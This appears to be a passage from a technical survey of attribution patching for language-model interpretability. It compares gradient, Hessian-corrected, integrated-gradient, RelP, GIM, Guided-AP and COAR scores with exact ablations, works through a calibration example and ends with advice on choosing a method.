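A single Hessian step can also make the estimate worse, because it assumes that the curvature at the start stays constant along the whole path. If a patch raises the logit difference from 1 to 9, the probability rises by 0.27. The gradient predicts a rise of 1.57, and the corrected estimate is a fall of 1.33.

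Zhang and Wang found both patterns in real models. The table gives the top-5 error, the measure used earlier for the five heads with the largest effects.

| Model and task | Gradient | One Hessian step | Five Hessian steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, later years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
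| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, five steps removed most of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, and five steps left it only slightly below its original level.

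The last three rows are strange because integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Ten points still left errors of 41% and 64% on facts, and on indirect objects in Pythia-410M, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error slightly, from 17.3% to 18.5%. Curvature could explain this only if the metric changed very erratically along the patch. It seems more likely that the scores and the measured effects were calculated differently, for example in how they were averaged over prompts. If so, the linear approximation caused only part of the large errors on factual prompts described earlier.

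The correction works better for typical components. One Hessian step lowered the median error from 4–7% to about 1% for attention heads, and from 33–35% to 12–16% for neurons whose gradient includes the activation function. It barely improved the scores for neurons whose gradient starts after the activation function, since those scores were already accurate. The step raised the score of L4H11, the head that the gradient badly underestimated, to 0.404, about half the true effect, and moved the head from 27th to 12th place.

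### When the correction costs more than the ablation

Correcting one head at a time with ten-point integrated gradients takes ten forward and ten backward passes per head. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which they treat as infeasible. But ablating a head takes only one forward pass and leaves no error to correct. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, ablating every head would take a thirtieth of the time, or about 20 GPU-hours.

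Computing the Hessian correction separately for each component has the same problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* timed several methods on the 14,336 neurons in single layers of Gemma-2-9B. The figures below are for the indirect object task, and the error is total absolute error divided by total absolute effect.

| Method | Seconds per layer | Error |
|---|---|---|
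| Gradient scores alone | 0.3 | 1.47% |
| Gradient scores, with some of the top scorers ablated | 2.6 | 1.29% |
| One Hessian step for the top 256 neurons | 18.7 | 1.32% |
| Five Hessian steps for the top 256 neurons | 169 | 1.31% |
| Eight-point integrated gradients for the top 256 neurons | 147 | 1.31% |
| Ablating all 14,336 neurons | 125 | 0% |

Correcting the scores of 256 neurons with five Hessian steps took longer than ablating all 14,336 neurons. Part of the gap may come from batching, since a GPU can run many ablations at once. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 ablations, but the ablations ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time.

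Processing all components together is much faster, but it changes what the scores estimate. Suppose two heads have strengths $p$ and $q$, both equal to 1, and the metric is $4pq$. Ablating either head alone lowers the metric by 4. If integrated gradients moves both heads towards zero together, the metric's slope with respect to each head shrinks along the way, and each head gets a score of −2. The scores add up to the correct joint effect of −4, but each is only half the effect of ablating that head alone.

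The same thing happens when one Hessian-vector product covers all heads at once, which is how Zhang and Wang describe making their correction fast on large models. If $\delta_i$ is the displacement of head $i$ and $H_{ij}$ is the block of the Hessian for heads $i$ and $j$, then head $i$'s part of the result is

$$\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

Only the first term belongs in a prediction for ablating head $i$ alone. The interactions in the sum can be far larger. For a typical head in Qwen3-8B, their combined size (the square root of the sum of squares) was 77 times the head's own curvature. The interactions cancel if we randomly flip the signs of the displacements and average over many repeats. But at that ratio, just reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 repeats, and the model has only 1,152 heads to ablate.

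### Changing the backward pass

Other methods keep the low cost of attribution patching and change how the gradient passes through the network. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a prediction among a network's inputs. In practice, this means treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass:

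- the number that each normalisation divides by
- the attention weights
- the factor by which an activation function such as GELU scales its input

RelP also halves the gradient where the network multiplies two signals together, as in a gated MLP. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

For the activation-function rule, whether this helps depends on the replacement value. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. If an ablation changes the input from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.95. Treating the factor as constant predicts this exactly, while the gradient predicts 2.17. But if a patch lowers the input from 2 to 1, the output falls by 1.11, and the gradient's prediction of 1.09 is closer than the constant factor's 0.98.

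Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models, patching the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. RelP correlated better with activation patching than the gradient did. The largest increase was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the Pearson correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A few components may account for much of that increase, since gradient estimates are known to be poor for the first MLP in GPT-2 Small. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, possibly because RelP holds attention weights fixed and so misses any effect that a head has by changing where later heads attend.

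These results include only correlations, so they don't show that RelP predicts the size of effects. In another test, RelP found circuits in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, with much less compute. But the two methods can still disagree. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36 in the study by Li and Subramani. Their circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

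*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM, a method designed to estimate joint effects. GIM also holds the normalisation fixed and halves the gradient at multiplications, but it keeps the gradient through the attention weights. It flattens those weights during the backward pass to counter the softmax redistribution described earlier.

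Edin and colleagues explain the halving with an example. An input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360 because it includes the full effect twice, once through the query and once through the key. Halving the prediction gives the right answer. However, if a component feeds only the query, the prediction is already correct, and halving it gives half the true effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a single factor of 2 is too coarse for individual components.

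GIM does well on the joint task it was designed for. On a benchmark that measures how much of the model's performance a method's circuits recover, it averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain gradients. Values above 1 mean the circuits outperform the full model on average, which they can do by leaving out components that hurt the answer. On another measure, which uses absolute scores and rewards circuits for matching the full model, GIM only equalled integrated gradients.

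GIM is a poor choice for someone who plans to ablate components one at a time, because it is usually worse than plain gradients at predicting the effects of single ablations. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found that it raised the top-5 error from 18% to 55%. It also identified fewer of the heads with the largest effects in 17 of 18 comparisons. Edin and colleagues say that the right estimate depends on whether the intervention changes several interacting attention scores or only one.

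### Flagging unreliable scores

Zhang and Wang also use the half-curvature term to flag scores that may be badly wrong. Their reliability score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta\right|}{\left|\delta\cdot\nabla_a M\right|},$$

so a high value means the gradient score is unreliable. For L4H11 it is 1.32.

They tested it on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting a score as bad if its relative error was above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the scores, including 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged scores were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all the scores were bad, so a flagged score was a little over twice as likely as average to be bad. Among the unflagged scores, about 3% were bad. The absence of a flag is therefore more reliable than its presence, though the test can still miss errors when the curvature is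 low at the start of the patch and grows later.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, correcting only the scores above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. This saving is questionable because the numerator of the reliability score is the correction itself. Anyone who has calculated it for a component can add it to the gradient score with almost no further computation. Correcting only some scores therefore saves computation only if a faster approximation identifies which ones to correct.

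The flags are more useful for deciding which components to ablate. But checking a component separately takes more compute than ablating it, so the flags are only worth using if one Hessian-vector product can screen many components at once.

### Ablating a few components to correct the rest

The errors of gradient scores follow patterns, so a few exact measurements can improve many other scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) uses this idea in its method, Guided-AP. On a single prompt, the errors of different components often have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign in 43–51% of cases, depending on the task.

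Guided-AP spends 256 ablations per layer on each prompt as follows:

1. Compute gradient scores for all neurons and sort them by absolute size into eight equal groups.
2. Ablate eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total.
3. Subtract the score from the measured effect for each of the 64, and take the median of these errors.
4. Ablate the 192 remaining neurons with the largest absolute scores.
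5. Use the exact effects where they are available, and add the median error to every other score.

The comparison method spends the same amount of time ablating the highest-scoring components and leaves the other scores unchanged. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was lower than the comparison method's by 17% for indirect objects, 26% for facts and 20% for subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11–24% on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B.

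These gains are small in absolute terms because gradient scores for single neurons were already accurate. In the runs timed above, Guided-AP lowered the error on indirect objects from about 1.3% to 0.95% of the total effect. Getting below 1% on that task by ablating top scorers alone took 7.9 times as long as using Guided-AP. For subject–verb agreement, ablating 32 top scorers reached 1% faster than Guided-AP did.

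Using the top scorers' errors to correct the other scores can make those scores less accurate, though it requires fewer ablations. The curvature term grows with the square of the patch's size, so components with large effects tend to have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose the scores of the 256 top scorers are too low by a median of 0.01, while those of the other 14,080 neurons are too low by about 0.001. Adding 0.01 to the other scores would make them too high by about 0.009.

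The same problem occurs in real data. Adding the median error of the top 256 to the remaining scores nearly doubled their average error on indirect objects and subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B. It increased the error in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The mean has a milder version of this weakness even in a representative sample, because a few large errors can dominate it. With the same 64 neurons, correcting by the median improved the indirect object scores by 17%, while correcting by the mean improved them by 5%.

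### Errors that recur across prompts

A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. In two language models, heads' average errors on one half of the calibration prompts correlated at 0.57–0.81 with their average errors on the other half. Guided-AP can therefore learn a correction for each head from some prompts and apply it to other prompts.

In this version, the study ran 1,600 ablations spread over 50 prompts. It averaged each head's errors and added that average to the head's average gradient score on 100 new prompts, without any further ablations. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, even though the ablations covered only 13–18% of the heads. Using curvature estimates with random signs in place of real ablations reduced the error by only 46%.

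Estimating average effects from the 1,600 measured effects alone, without gradient scores, gave errors 6 to 15 times larger. This is probably because effects vary more between prompts than the scores' errors do. For example, suppose a head's effects on three prompts are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and its scores are 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8. Ablating the head on any one of these prompts is enough to find the error of 0.2, but not the average effect.

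The correction failed on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the error by 52%. The study suggests selection bias as the cause. On each prompt, it ablated the heads with the highest scores first, so it measured many heads mostly on prompts where their scores were unusually high. Their errors on those prompts may not match their average errors. Suppose a head's error averages 0.01 across all prompts but 0.04 on the measured ones. Correcting its scores by 0.04 would leave an average error of 0.03 in the opposite direction, three times the original size. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Choosing the prompts at random for each head would avoid this bias.

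Learning a correction also takes time. In the cases where the correction for averages helps at all, the study estimates that it becomes worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, running more ablations was always better.

### Fitting scores to ablations of random sets

If the goal is to predict the effect of removing many components together, one can fit the scores to such ablations directly. Component attribution via regression (COAR), the method of Shah and colleagues, does this for one input at a time:

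1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the components, ablate them together and record the output.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random sets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components remain. Each coefficient is that component's score.

The regression puts the scores in the units of the output, so they need no separate scaling factor. But a score now estimates a component's average effect when a certain share of the others is also missing, so its size depends on that share. The earlier examples of two heads and 4 logits show why. When either head is enough, removing one changes the output only if the other is also missing, but when the answer needs both, removing one changes the output only if the other is still present.

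| Share of components ablated | Score if either head is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One head at a time | 0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Scores fitted at 10% also fail to predict the effect of ablating both heads. If either head alone is enough, their scores add up to a drop of 0.8, but the actual drop is 4.0.

In practice, predictions become less accurate slowly as the share of ablated components grows. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for the small image classifier mentioned earlier with 10% of its filters ablated. On new random sets of filters, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. Correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right, so someone who needs sizes should fit the scores at the share they plan to ablate.

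COAR used 50,000 ablations for this classifier, about 22 times as many as ablating each filter once. That much computation makes sense for someone who wants to search through many possible sets, as Shah and colleagues did when choosing model edits. For instance, they used the scores to choose eight of the 22,720 filters in a larger classifier, and ablating those eight cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy.

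### A worked calibration

A simple calibration takes far fewer ablations. Suppose a researcher has gradient scores for 1,000 heads and suspects the scores are too large. She sorts the heads by absolute score, draws a few at random from each part of the range, and ablates them. She uses some of these heads to estimate the correction and the rest to test it. A real study would use perhaps 30 to 60 heads for the estimate, but six are enough to show the method.

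| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Effect | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The slope through the origin is

$$b_0 = \frac{\sum s_i e_i}{\sum s_i^2} = \frac{3.16}{6.06} \approx 0.52,$$

so one possible correction is to multiply every score by 0.52. The other is a shift. The errors (effect minus score) are −0.9, −0.7, −0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0.2, with a median of −0.2, so she could subtract 0.2 from every score. She then tries both on the four heads she set aside.

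| Held-out head | Score | Score × 0.52 | Score − 0.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.31 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.35 | |

The original scores are slightly worse at predicting size than a guess of zero for every head, which would give an error of 0.38. The shift barely helps, but multiplying by the slope removes most of the error because the errors grow with the scores. A shift suits errors that are about the same for every component, like those of the many small neurons that Guided-AP corrects.

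If neither correction had predicted the effects of ablating the held-out heads better than both the original scores and a prediction of zero, she should have used the scores only for ranking. A successful correction applies only to the model, task, metric and type of ablation she tested. The Pythia results for direct contributions show how badly a factor can transfer between models.

### Choosing what to run

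The cheapest adequate option depends on what the researcher will do with the numbers.

- If there is enough compute to ablate every component on every prompt, do that. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so 100 prompts take 14,400 short forward passes.
- If the scores only decide which components to test next, their order is enough. Use plain gradient scores, and make the shortlist several times longer than the number of components you expect to find, since important heads like L4H11 can rank far too low. Ablate the shortlist and about 100 random components from the rest. If none of the 100 has a large effect, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 3% of the rest do.
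- If the sizes of many single effects matter, such as when adding up a component type's separate effects, calibrate the scores on a random sample and test the correction on held-out components. For averages over thousands of prompts, learn a separate correction for each component, using randomly chosen prompts.
- If you need to compare many possible sets of components, fit scores to ablations of random sets of about the intended size, and use them to pick a few candidates.
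- If a conclusion depends on one particular component, ablate it. A correction that is right on average can still be badly wrong for that component, especially if the network has backups for it.
- If you plan to remove or keep a set of components, ablate together everything you would remove. This takes one forward pass per prompt however many components there are, and it includes interactions that no sum of separate scores can capture.
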